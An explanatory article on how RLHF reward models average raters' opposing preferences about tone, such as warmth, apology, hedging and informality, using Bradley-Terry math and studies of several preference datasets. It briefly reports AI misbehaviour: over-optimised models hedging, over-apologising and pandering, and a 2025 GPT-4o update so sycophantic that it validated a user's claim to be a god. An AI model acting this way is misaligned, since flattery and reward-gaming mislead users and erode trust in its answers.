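# How reward models average tone features that users value in opposite directions

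## Preference labels, reward models and features of tone

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that continue a text by predicting the next word or fragment of a word. A model trained only on web text does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further, partly on people's judgments of its replies. Raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to build a reward model, a second program that scores any reply, and then adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

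Raters judge a reply's tone as well as its content. Some like an assistant to be warm, apologise for mistakes and signal doubt, while others find these habits tiresome. But the reward model gives each reply a single score that is the same for everybody. When raters want opposite things, it is not obvious what that score measures or how an assistant trained on it will talk.

### One comparison from start to finish

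Suppose a user tells an assistant that the spreadsheet formula it gave them adds up the wrong column, and the assistant drafts two replies. Reply A reads, "I'm so sorry about that, and thank you for catching it! I think it should probably add up column D." Reply B reads, "It should add up column D." Both replies give the same correct answer, but Reply A adds an apology, warmth (friendly, caring or encouraging wording) and hedging (wording that marks a statement as uncertain or conditional), while Reply B is curt.

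A rater reads the conversation, sees two replies, A and B, side by side and picks one. Often the form asks for more than a choice. In early work at Anthropic, raters used an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) notes that Anthropic, like others, reduced each answer to a binary signal before training. A rater who finds A delightful and a rater who finds it slightly less irritating than B therefore produce the same signal. One exception is Llama 2, for which Meta added a margin to the training formula that reflected how far apart the two ratings were.

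A preference label records only the conversation, the chosen reply and the rejected reply. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents preference data in this form and warns against treating it as ground truth. People make these judgments under instructions and time pressure and within a culture. Two reasonable raters may disagree, and a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

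The triple does not record who the rater was. The rater may have been a contractor late in a long shift or the person whose spreadsheet broke. Such facts are hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but does not reach the reward model. The difference could matter a good deal for an apology, since an outside rater is judging an apology owed to someone else. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the replies, since this might encourage flattery. When developers combine many raters' choices without recording who made which, the result is pooled data, and the hidden context can no longer be recovered.

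### From choices to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the conversation and the reply into a single number. A reward model that gives one number for each prompt and reply is called a scalar reward model. The numbers for the two replies are r(A) and r(B).

To connect scores with choices, developers borrow an assumption from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

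P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater picks A is 0.5; if A leads by 1 it is 0.73, and if A leads by 3 it is 0.95. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. Adding ten to both changes no prediction, so a reward of 4.2 means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, concludes that developers should test a reward model on comparisons it has not trained on, instead of reading its raw score as a measure of worth. The book also stresses that using the Bradley-Terry model does not mean claiming that human values are "literally scalar or logistic". The model is attractive because it yields a simple loss.

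The loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. For one comparison it is the cross-entropy

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which is close to zero when the chosen reply already leads by a wide margin and grows large when the rejected reply leads. Say that ten raters compare A with B, and seven choose A. The table works out the loss for three possible gaps between the scores.

| r(A) − r(B) | Predicted probability of A | Loss for each choice of A | Loss for each choice of B | Average over the ten |
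|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.73 |

The middle row shows the gap with the best average fit, log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, at which the predicted probability equals the observed share. A wider gap fits the seven votes better, but it fits the other three so much worse that the average fit declines. The fitted gap therefore reproduces the split of the vote and would be the same whatever the reasons for the votes.

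Real data are much sparser than ten votes on one pair. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that a small subset of people judge a sparse set of prompts and replies, and that the reward model must generalise from their comparisons to new prompts, new replies and a wider public. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method became standard, OpenAI trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts. A reward model trained on so many different conversations has to learn patterns they share. If apologetic replies tend to win, an apology will tend to raise the score in conversations that no rater saw.

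### From a score to an assistant

In the second stage the assistant writes replies to a fresh set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the assistant's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The target has two parts:

maximise: average r(reply) − β × KL(new assistant ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new assistant's probabilities have drifted from those of the model it started as, and β sets how strongly training penalizes this drift. When β is small, as Halpern and colleagues observe, even a small gap in score between two replies can shift a large share of the probability to the higher-scoring one. Developers often repeat the two stages, collecting new choices on the new assistant's replies before each round, according to Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues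 (2023) in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*.

The penalty is there because the score is only a proxy for what people want. If training optimises the score too hard, the assistant drifts towards replies that score well without being any better. Lambert lists common signs of this over-optimisation in early chat models, including hedging, over-apologising, self-doubt and pandering. Two of reply A's three tone features are on that list, at least in exaggerated form. According to Lambert, it is still an open research question which error in the process produces these signs. The reward model may fit the raters' choices badly, training may exploit the reward model, or the raters' choices may differ from what users want.

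Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as the baseline. DPO fits the same Bradley-Terry model, but replaces the reward score with the log of the ratio between a reply's probability under the assistant and its probability under the starting model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that DPO therefore has the same problem of combining the preferences of people who disagree.

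### Where preference rewards stand in current systems

Developers now use other training signals alongside learned preference rewards. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so developers reward correct answers directly. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, went through a long stage of this training. Its final stage combined automatic checks on reasoning problems with preference reward models for general requests, a combination Lambert describes as polishing the model.

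For requests without a checkable answer, many teams have a language model grade each reply using a rubric, a written list of criteria that is often specific to one prompt. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that these grades are also combined into one scalar reward, and that developers may want to reward style alongside correctness. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) adds together rubric scores, an overall score and code-based checks of features such as length, keywords and formatting. The weights follow fixed rules, and the method does not explicitly resolve severe disagreement among the sources. Code-based checks could count the apologies in reply A but could not determine whether this user wanted one.

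A language model applying written rules can also replace the human rater. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a model reads two replies and a principle from a written constitution, then picks the reply that fits the principle better. These choices train a reward model in the usual way. Anthropic has shaped Claude's personality with a variant in which the model ranks its own replies against written character traits, without human data. When a company sets the tone this way, the result presumably depends less on disagreement among raters and more on the taste of whoever wrote the traits.

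Price also favors labels from language models. Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a language model costs less than a cent. Companies still use human comparisons and treat them as a competitive advantage, but the balance between the two in the latest models is not public. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are high in noise and low in bias, and synthetic data the reverse. A major open question is how much of that "noise" is really disagreement between people.

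### Tone features, valence and intensity

A tone feature is a property of a reply's phrasing that can vary while the content stays fixed. Warmth and apology fit this definition easily, but hedging fits less well, because deleting "probably" changes what the user learns if there is real doubt about column D. In the running example the correction is not in doubt, so the hedge affects only tone.

Tone and content are seldom so easy to separate outside constructed examples. Lambert illustrates style with two answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt answer recommends practice and sleep and tells the user to stop overthinking. The supportive one calls the reaction normal and gives much the same advice, but it also suggests picking the one or two points that the audience should remember. A rater may prefer the supportive answer because it is kinder or because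 it includes the extra tip.

A feature's valence for a rater is whether it raises or lowers the reply's value for that rater. Its intensity is how strongly the rater likes or dislikes it. Suppose reply A's tone, taken as a whole, changes its value relative to B by +2 for Ana, +0.5 for Ben and −1 for Carla, in the units of the reward. If they choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, Ana picks A 88 percent of the time, Ben 62 percent and Carla 27 percent. Ana and Ben differ only in intensity. Ana and Carla have opposite valences, because the same feature in the same situation raises the reply's value for Ana and lowers it for Carla.

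A single choice reveals little of this. Ben will pick B fairly often, and when he does, his label is the same as Carla's. The three features also appear together in A, so Carla might welcome the apology and reject A only because "I think" and "probably" annoy her in an answer about a plain fact.

Reply A is also somewhat ingratiating, meaning that it seeks approval through praise, agreement and reassurance. Sycophancy is the strongest form of this, in which an assistant agrees with or praises the user whether or not the user deserves it. Reply A does not go that far, since the user was right and the mistake was real. It would have been sycophantic if the user had been wrong and the assistant had still apologised and "corrected" a sound formula. In April 2025, for example, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it so agreeable that it validated a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet".

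### The question for a single score

When Ana's and Carla's choices are pooled in one dataset without their names, the Bradley-Terry formula has a single r(A) to represent both a rater who likes A's tone and a rater who finds it annoying. Standard practice, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, treats the two raters as interchangeable and their disagreement as noisy observation of a common truth. That is sensible for accidental mistakes, which average out as data accumulate, but Carla's dislike of reply A will not average out, however many times she votes.

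When raters really disagree, fitting the score combines their preferences in a particular way, even if nobody chose that way deliberately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* states that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference", and that the score depends on how the pairs are sampled, the assumed model of choice and the loss. (Under ideal conditions, the score ranks replies by their Borda count, the average probability that raters choose a reply over the other available ones.) Dumoulin and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that such methods could have trouble learning from raters with diverse viewpoints. How much trouble these methods have with tone depends on whether the disagreement in the data is mostly like that between Ana and Carla or mostly like that between Ana and Ben, and nobody can tell which from a file of anonymous choices.

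## Telling opposed tastes from differences of degree, context and noise

Opposite valence describes what raters tend to choose, and a single vote is one sample of that tendency. For a fixed conversation and reply content, let v be the amount that a tone feature adds to the reply's value for one rater. The feature has opposite valence if v is positive for some raters and negative for others, and if each rater's v would have the same sign next week. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater choosing many times picks the reply with the feature more than half the time if v is positive and less than half the time if v is negative. For reply A's tone, v is therefore positive for Ana (88 percent) and Ben (62 percent) and negative for Carla (27 percent).

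### Four other ways to split a vote

Raters can split their votes even when none of them dislikes a reply's tone. If every rater had v = 0.2 for reply A's tone, each would pick A 55 percent of the time, and 45 percent of the votes would go to B although nobody found A annoying. Telling Ben from Carla requires asking each of them repeatedly and seeing which reply they pick more often. Some reward models give every rater a reliability number, which multiplies the gap between the scores. A positive multiplier can make Ben's predicted choices more erratic than Ana's, but it cannot reverse which reply the model expects Carla to prefer.

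Votes can also split because the situations differ. Dana wants warmth when she writes about her father's death and none when she asks about a formula, so her votes on warmth differ without any disagreement between users. People may also imagine different situations without realizing it. Ana may picture the spreadsheet user as a nervous beginner, while Carla pictures an accountant with a deadline. If they would agree once they knew who the user was, their tastes are not opposed.

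Emil clicks without reading. If he sees the same two replies again in a different order, he will pick the same one about half the time.

Farah thinks either reply would do and would gladly press a "no preference" button, but the form doesn't have one, so she has to choose a reply. Her clicks look like Emil's. Pairs that give a rater little to prefer are fairly common. In *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), three raters sorted 150 pairs from six preference datasets and judged the two replies to be paraphrases of each other in 26 of them.

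### Even votes and repeated votes

Suppose that a thousand people compare A with B and the vote is exactly even. Three very different groups of raters could have produced it:

| Raters | Two different raters disagree | One rater disagrees with their own earlier choice | "No preference" answers, if the form allows them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All waver, leaning neither way | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always want A, half always want B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
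| None has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The anonymous vote is the same in every row. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that this ambiguity is general. They count a choice of A as +1, a choice of B as −1 and no preference as 0, and describe the raters with three numbers: the average answer μ, the variance τ of raters' individual averages, and the share α of "no preference" answers. Anonymous forced choices reveal only μ, through P(A) = (1 + μ)/2. For a given μ, every combination of α and τ with α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ² fits the same votes, so collecting more votes would not distinguish between them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) has a related result that, without information about who the raters are, no method that fits parameters by minimising a loss summed over comparisons, as reward model training does, can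 consistently estimate the spread of rewards across users.

Repeated choices by the same person provide the missing information. Saravanan and colleagues show that τ/2 equals the rate at which two different raters disagree minus the rate at which one rater disagrees with their own earlier choice. In a crowd where half the people are like Ana and half are like Carla, reply A gets 57 percent of the votes. Two different raters disagree 49 percent of the time, and a single rater disagrees with their own earlier choice 30 percent of the time, so the gap is 19 points.

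But a crowd of Anas and Bens also has a gap, of about 3 points, because lasting differences in intensity count towards τ too. A stricter test compares how often raters change sides with how often they vote for B. If nobody prefers B, each rater picks B with some probability q of at most one half, and changes sides on a repeat with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at least q. Across the whole crowd, changes of side must then be at least as common as votes for B. If they are less common, some raters must prefer B, and if A still wins the vote, others must prefer A. The test detects opposed tastes among the Anas and Carlas, where 30 percent change sides and 43 percent of votes go to B, but not among the Anas and Bens, where the figures are 34 and 25 percent.

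The test works only if raters judge the replies again instead of remembering their first answer. The replies also have to swap positions the second time, or a rater who habitually clicks on the left would seem to have a consistent taste.

Few preference datasets contain the necessary repeats. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, point to LM Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers. Its January 2024 dataset held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three votes per user on average.

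### The random-slope model

A researcher can get much of the same information from many different pairs, provided that each rater judges a good number of them and the file records who judged what. The usual tool is a random-slope model. For rater i,

P(first reply over second) = σ(wᵢ × d + other differences)

where d is how much more of the feature the first reply has, and wᵢ is the rater's own weight, or slope, on that feature. The "other differences" cover content, length and the remaining tone features. This is how the model can find out whether Carla objects to the apology or to "probably", as long as the two features do not always occur together. The model assumes that the slopes follow a normal distribution with mean b and standard deviation t.

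The share of raters whose slope has the opposite sign to the average is then

minority share = Φ(−|b| / t)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For b = 0.2 and t = 0.4, the ratio is −0.5 and the share is Φ(−0.5) ≈ 0.31. The average rater mildly likes the feature, and 31 percent dislike it.

A pooled vote on two replies that differ only in this feature would split about 55 to 45, and it would split the same way if t were zero and nobody disliked the feature. Repeating the same pair would separate the two cases only slowly. Two different raters would disagree 49.5 percent of the time, and a single rater would disagree with their own earlier choice 47.7 percent of the time. Distinguishing that difference from chance with reasonable confidence would take about 3,000 repeated pairs. When tastes are weak, a researcher therefore needs many varied comparisons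 from each rater.

The 31 percent figure also depends heavily on the bell shape of the distribution. If four raters in five have a slope of exactly 0 and the fifth has a slope of 1, the mean is still 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, but nobody dislikes the feature. If half the raters have a slope of 0.6 and the other half −0.2, the mean and standard deviation are again the same, but 50 percent dislike it. Researchers have estimated b and t from real ratings for warmth and informality, but working out how many people like or dislike a feature also requires looking at individual slopes. The model also needs separate slopes for separate situations. With only one slope, Dana's love of warmth in replies about grief and her dislike of it in replies about spreadsheets would average out to apparent indifference.

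### Contested pairs in two datasets

Developers usually release one combined label per pair, which hides how the raters split. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained and released the individual judgments behind two datasets built mostly from real users' requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies. Four raters judged each pair, either calling it a tie or rating one reply slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each reply separately from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a difference of two or more as a significant one.

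"Diverging Preferences" classes a pair of replies as diverging if its raters disagreed about which reply was better, leaving out pairs where everyone chose a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39 percent of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset diverged, as did 24 percent of those in HelpSteer2.

To find out why, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

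| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
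| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, not raters' mistakes. The table supports the view that raters often split over the manner of a reply, but it has no category for warmth, hedging or apology. The nearest category is disagreement between two kinds of refusal, where one example pairs a reply that opens with "I apologize" with one that does not.

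The evidence that these causes reflect lasting tastes is weaker. The analysis uses only one judgment per rater for each pair, and the researchers inferred the causes by reading the replies. When three of the researchers labelled a fresh set of 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Raters may split between a long reply and a short one because some of them always want detail, or because none of them has a strong preference. Noise alone can also produce a lot of disagreement. If four raters all shared Ana's taste and each chose A 88 percent of the time, at least one would choose the other reply in 40 percent of cases.

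The second finding does not depend on the reason for the split. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and examined how strongly each one favored whichever reply it scored higher. These are the average probabilities for the Bradley-Terry models:

| Training data | Agreed pairs | Diverging pairs | Significant preferences on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
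| MultiPref, majority label | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| MultiPref, every vote | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| HelpSteer2, majority label | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| HelpSteer2, every vote | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The models favored one response about as strongly in contested pairs as in agreed ones. Training on majority labels explains part of this, since a three-to-one vote is recorded as a plain win. But training on every vote made the models less confident about all pairs without teaching them which ones were contested. When the researchers used a small score gap as a sign of disagreement, it identified the significantly diverging pairs slightly worse than chance. Language models acting as judges did little better. On MultiPref, one chose a winner in 74 percent of diverging pairs and 73 percent of agreed ones.

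### How much of the disagreement lasts

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that many labels reflect any taste. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that the same people's answers to some policy questions were barely correlated over time. They distinguish genuine preferences from non-attitudes (answers from people with no opinion), constructed preferences (judgments put together on the spot from whatever stands out) and measurement artifacts (caused, for instance, by misreading the task). They argue that only genuine preferences call for methods that respect diversity.

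Their evidence comes from two datasets of ratings. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful a request was from 0 to 100. The researchers looked for pairs of very similar items that the same rater had scored at least 15 points apart. They found this gap in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent). Many of the PRISM cases are less clear, because only 65 of the 136 involved the same reply, and a person may reasonably score different replies differently. In the strictest set of 44 cases, where the prompt, reply and model were all the same, the researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

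One of the 44 cases comes close to the subject of tone. A user wrote "Hello", the assistant answered "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the same rater scored this answer 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. If that rater had voted only once, the vote would have been used to train a reward model as evidence about cheerful greetings. The researchers selected all 44 cases because their ratings were inconsistent, so the cases cannot show what share of all ratings reflects no real preference. The researchers also classified a case as a non-attitude partly because they could not imagine a real preference about such content, but people who dislike cheerful greetings may have one.

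In PluriHarms, leaving out the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent raters gave scores 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency did not simply cancel out. But PluriHarms measured inconsistency by how widely a person's scores varied within a theme such as privacy, compared with random groups of prompts. A rater who carefully separated mild requests from severe ones could count as inconsistent, and one who scored everything in the theme near 100 would appear very consistent.

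These were also ratings rather than choices, and a rater in a generous mood may add 30 points to both replies and still prefer the same one. There is little direct evidence on repeated choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten people compared the same pairs of replies again after three days. They preferred the same reply in 68 percent of 75 comparisons, rising to 74 percent where they had first called one reply much better and falling to 59 percent where they had called it slightly better.

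That is well above chance, and roughly what we would see if each person picked their favourite 80 percent of the time, which suggests real preferences with a lot of noise. Four raters with the same preferences and that much noise would fail to be unanimous on 59 percent of pairs. Noise could therefore account for much of the divergence in MultiPref, though the tasks differ and there is no evidence that it does. If people reversed their choices as often when judging tone, the stricter test for opposite valence could succeed only on votes closer than 68 to 32.

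Repetition also fails to reveal a problem that Ghafouri and colleagues describe, in which one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will answer consistently, so they will look like Carla and Ana. But they might agree if the instructions asked which reply they would personally like to receive. The solution is to ask a clearer question, and adapting the assistant to each rater would be a mistake.

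### Losing replies that raters would accept

A forced choice also hides how much a rater would mind getting the other reply. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge replies to 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three replies, and three people marked each reply as acceptable or not. In 70 percent of cases, a person accepted more than one reply to a prompt. For 79 percent of the prompts, at least two replies were each acceptable to two or more of the three people.

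Picking one winner per prompt gave a misleading picture of support. The replies in the third position won only 14 of the 107 prompts, but a majority accepted them in 73. Chua and colleagues argue that forced choice can make people appear to agree, as reward modelling assumes they do, because it always produces a winner even when people would have been content with several replies.

The 79 percent reflects how readily participants accepted replies and does not show that they agreed about which ones deserved approval. They accepted 65 percent of all replies, and if they had done so at random, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved replies. The written reasons are better evidence, because participants often gave a coherent local or practical ground for accepting a reply that lost.

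A user can also prefer one of two replies while accepting both. Carla may pick B nearly every time and still find A perfectly usable. She and Ana then have opposite tastes, but an assistant that always talks like A does Carla very little harm. If she would mark A unacceptable, the conflict is much more serious, but her votes would look the same.

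## Disagreement over warmth and informality

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on who likes a warm or informal tone. The team had a program find how paired replies differ, without starting from a list of tone features, and then checked which differences predicted the raters' choices. They used seven public datasets and left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems.

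### How the method finds features

An embedding model first turns each reply into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one list from the other captures how the two replies differ, but people cannot interpret the resulting numbers directly. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, therefore learns to reconstruct the difference from 32 features, using only about four of them for a typical pair. This limit forces the features to capture differences that recur across many pairs, such as one reply using emojis and the other not. A feature's value is positive if reply A has more of it, negative if reply B does, and zero if the replies do not differ on it.

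A language model then reads five pairs with high values of a feature and writes a short description of how the replies differ. A second language model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if the second model's answers track the feature's values better than chance. About 20 of the 32 features in each dataset passed.

The last step is a logistic regression, which uses the same σ as the Bradley-Terry model. It estimates how a feature changes a reply's chance of winning when the difference in length stays fixed. Movva and colleagues report this effect as a change in win rate. An effect of +7 points means that, other things equal, the reply with more of the feature wins about 53.5 percent of the time and the other reply wins about 46.5 percent.

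These few features predict choices fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model trained on the same data. (AUC is the chance that a model gives reply A a higher probability of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that A lost, so guessing scores 0.5.) In one dataset, raters also explained their choices, and 60 percent of their reasons matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33 percent for random features. But a feature that predicts choices need not cause them. The regression controls only for length, so an informal reply could win because it is also more candid.

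### Informality in different datasets

Five of the datasets received most of the attention. LM Arena and PRISM have come up already. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's 2022 collection of comparisons for training a helpful and harmless assistant, Community Alignment contains conversations about people's values, and the Reddit data pair up comments that people wrote under the same post. These are the features closest to warmth and informality:

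| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Reddit | Anecdotes and encouragement instead of concrete guidance | +10 |
| LM Arena | No pleasantries or commentary | +5 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9 |
| PRISM | General emotional support instead of practical advice | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity | +14 |
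| HH-RLHF | Affirmation or good wishes | 0 |
| Community Alignment | Focus on emotions, empathy and mental well-being | −5 |

Some of the smaller effects may be due to chance, since only 7 of the 22 features described for LM Arena and 13 of the 23 for PRISM reliably predicted choices. PRISM raters favored both a formal tone and emotional support, which suggests that people can prefer warmth without preferring informality.

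Each dataset has its own features, which makes the rows hard to compare, so the researchers had a language model judge 10,000 random pairs from each dataset on the same twelve general features. The effects of several features changed sign between datasets. Jokes and an informal, expressive tone helped a reply on Reddit and in LM Arena but counted against it in PRISM and HH-RLHF. The largest effect in PRISM was a dislike of informality. A critical stance that stressed harms and bad consequences helped a reply on Reddit but hurt it in Community Alignment.

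Raters disliked hedging more consistently, although these features seldom distinguish it from failing to answer. Replies that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points in HH-RLHF, and replies that expressed uncertainty instead of answering lost 10 in PRISM. Cautious, noncommittal framing lost 21 points in LM Arena, and definitive answers gained 8 on Reddit. But PRISM's raters also penalised definitive opinions by 8 points, and Community Alignment's raters hardly cared (+1) whether an answer depended on the user's circumstances. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on HH-RLHF may learn to penalise all uncertainty, even though the raters only wanted an answer where one was possible.

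### Why the reversals are weak evidence of opposed tastes

The Reddit and PRISM datasets also differ in almost every other way, so we can't conclude that Reddit has many people like Ana and PRISM has many like Carla.

PRISM's organisers encouraged participants to raise contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where a joke is riskier than in a thread about cooking. PRISM's replies also come from 21 language models, while Reddit's come from people, who have real anecdotes to tell. Informality may also be a proxy for different features in each dataset. PRISM's formal replies were also the ones without inflammatory or partisan language. In LM Arena, refusing a request carried a penalty of 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. If refusals tend to sound stiff, informal replies gain votes there simply because more of them comply.

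The raters also did different tasks. On Reddit, people who chose to read a thread voted on its comments, and nobody compared the two comments in a pair. The winner is the comment with at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other.

Raters with identical preferences could therefore produce the whole pattern. Suppose that for everyone, an informal tone adds 0.4 to a reply's value in casual conversation and subtracts 0.4 in serious conversation. If 90% of conversations in one dataset are casual and 10% in another, the average effect of informality is +0.32 in the first and −0.32 in the second, even though no one disagrees. It would also be a mistake to infer agreement from matching averages, since two datasets with the same average effect could each contain many people who prefer the opposite.

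### Differences between raters within one dataset

Community Alignment allows a better test because it records who made each choice, and many of its raters judged a large number of conversations. Movva and colleagues estimated a separate slope for each rater and feature, then fitted the random-slope model described earlier to find the mean slope b and the standard deviation t. They call a feature subjective if t is large. The estimates were fairly stable. When they split the raters into two halves and ranked the features by t in each, the two rankings correlated at 0.77.

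The table lists the five most subjective features and the feature closest to warmth. The last column shows the result of applying the earlier formula, Φ(−|b|/t), to these figures.

| Feature | Mean slope b | Standard deviation t | Raters against the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Concrete suggestions without ethical or philosophical reframing | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
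| Environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflection instead of practical detail | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Personal emotions, empathy and psychological well-being | −0.02 | 0.08 | 40% |

Raters disagree most about format. Most want lists, but the researchers estimate that 18 percent prefer paragraphs. Raters' preferences vary less than two thirds as much on any other feature.

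Raters disagree about warmth even though the emotional feature is among the five least subjective of the 31 that the researchers analysed. Their slopes lie close together, but around zero, so they can still have opposite signs. As the last column shows, on the normal model 40 percent of raters lean towards the emotional reply and 60 percent lean away from it.

The strength of raters' preferences matters more. The feature is active in only a tenth of pairs, so its typical size in those pairs is about three standard deviations. In such a pair, if nothing else differed, a rater whose slope was one t above the mean would pick the more emotional reply about 55 percent of the time, and a rater one t below the mean about 42 percent. The same calculation for prose gives 53 and 12 percent. So if raters in these data are split over emotional content, many fall on each side, but their preferences are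 very weak. The split may be even smaller than these figures suggest, because the researchers give no margin of error for t, and some of the 0.08 could be sampling noise.

A more basic problem with using this dataset to study tone is that its replies vary little in style. The organisers had one language model write four candidates with "diverse values", and these differ a great deal in what they recommend but, as Movva and colleagues point out, rather little in how they are written. The emotional feature also mostly concerns subject matter. A reply can advise someone to look after their mental health in flat language, and a reply about an unemotional subject such as spreadsheets can be warm. A better proxy for tone might be the feature "avoids personalization; uses impersonal, analytical descriptions", which lowered the win rate by 9 points. It is not among the five most or five least subjective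 features, so its t lies between 0.08 and 0.21. A value in that range is consistent with a real minority preferring the impersonal style, but does not establish that one exists.

Movva and colleagues also tested whether knowing a rater's taste helps predict their choices. They fitted a general model to the less active raters, then used up to 16 conversations from each of the more active ones to adjust only that person's slope for prose versus lists. This raised the AUC on the person's remaining conversations by up to 1.1 points. When only a few conversations were available, choosing those whose replies differed most in format helped. The gain is small even though prose versus lists is the most divisive feature in the dataset, and adjusting for emotional content would presumably yield much less. The researchers see an advantage in adjusting one chosen feature at a time, because an assistant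 could then learn that a user likes paragraphs without also learning to echo their politics.

### Human-like tone

*HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) started from the hypothesis that people prefer replies that sound less human. Its measure uses GPT-2, an old language model, to compare how probable the first 300 characters of a reply are after "He said" or "She said" with how probable they are after "It said". "Hello!" scores high and computer code scores low. A similar score for warmth compares speakers such as a friend or mentor with others such as a stranger or dictator. The two scores correlate at 0.45, so warmth is only one part of sounding human.

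In all five datasets examined, the preferred replies sounded less human and less warm on average than the rejected ones. Four of the datasets reflect human raters, while UltraFeedback contains the judgments of a language model. The differences were small, and the largest was in PRISM, where preferred replies sounded about 4 percent less human. Greetings in PRISM were the one apparent exception by topic, with preferred replies sounding 3 percent more human, but that difference was not statistically significant.

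This seems to conflict with the finding that informality wins votes on Reddit and in LM Arena, since two of the five datasets come from those sites. Different measures could explain the conflict. Jokes, exclamations and emojis count as informal, whereas a high human-likeness score often comes from "I" and other pronouns. Human-like replies also tend to be shorter, and Cheng and colleagues did not control for length, so part of the apparent dislike may be a preference for longer answers. The replies also differ in content. In one of their examples, a user asks how to make some code asynchronous. The preferred reply explains several ways, and the rejected one opens with "No problem, I can help you with that!" Even a rater who likes a friendly manner might choose the reply with the explanation.

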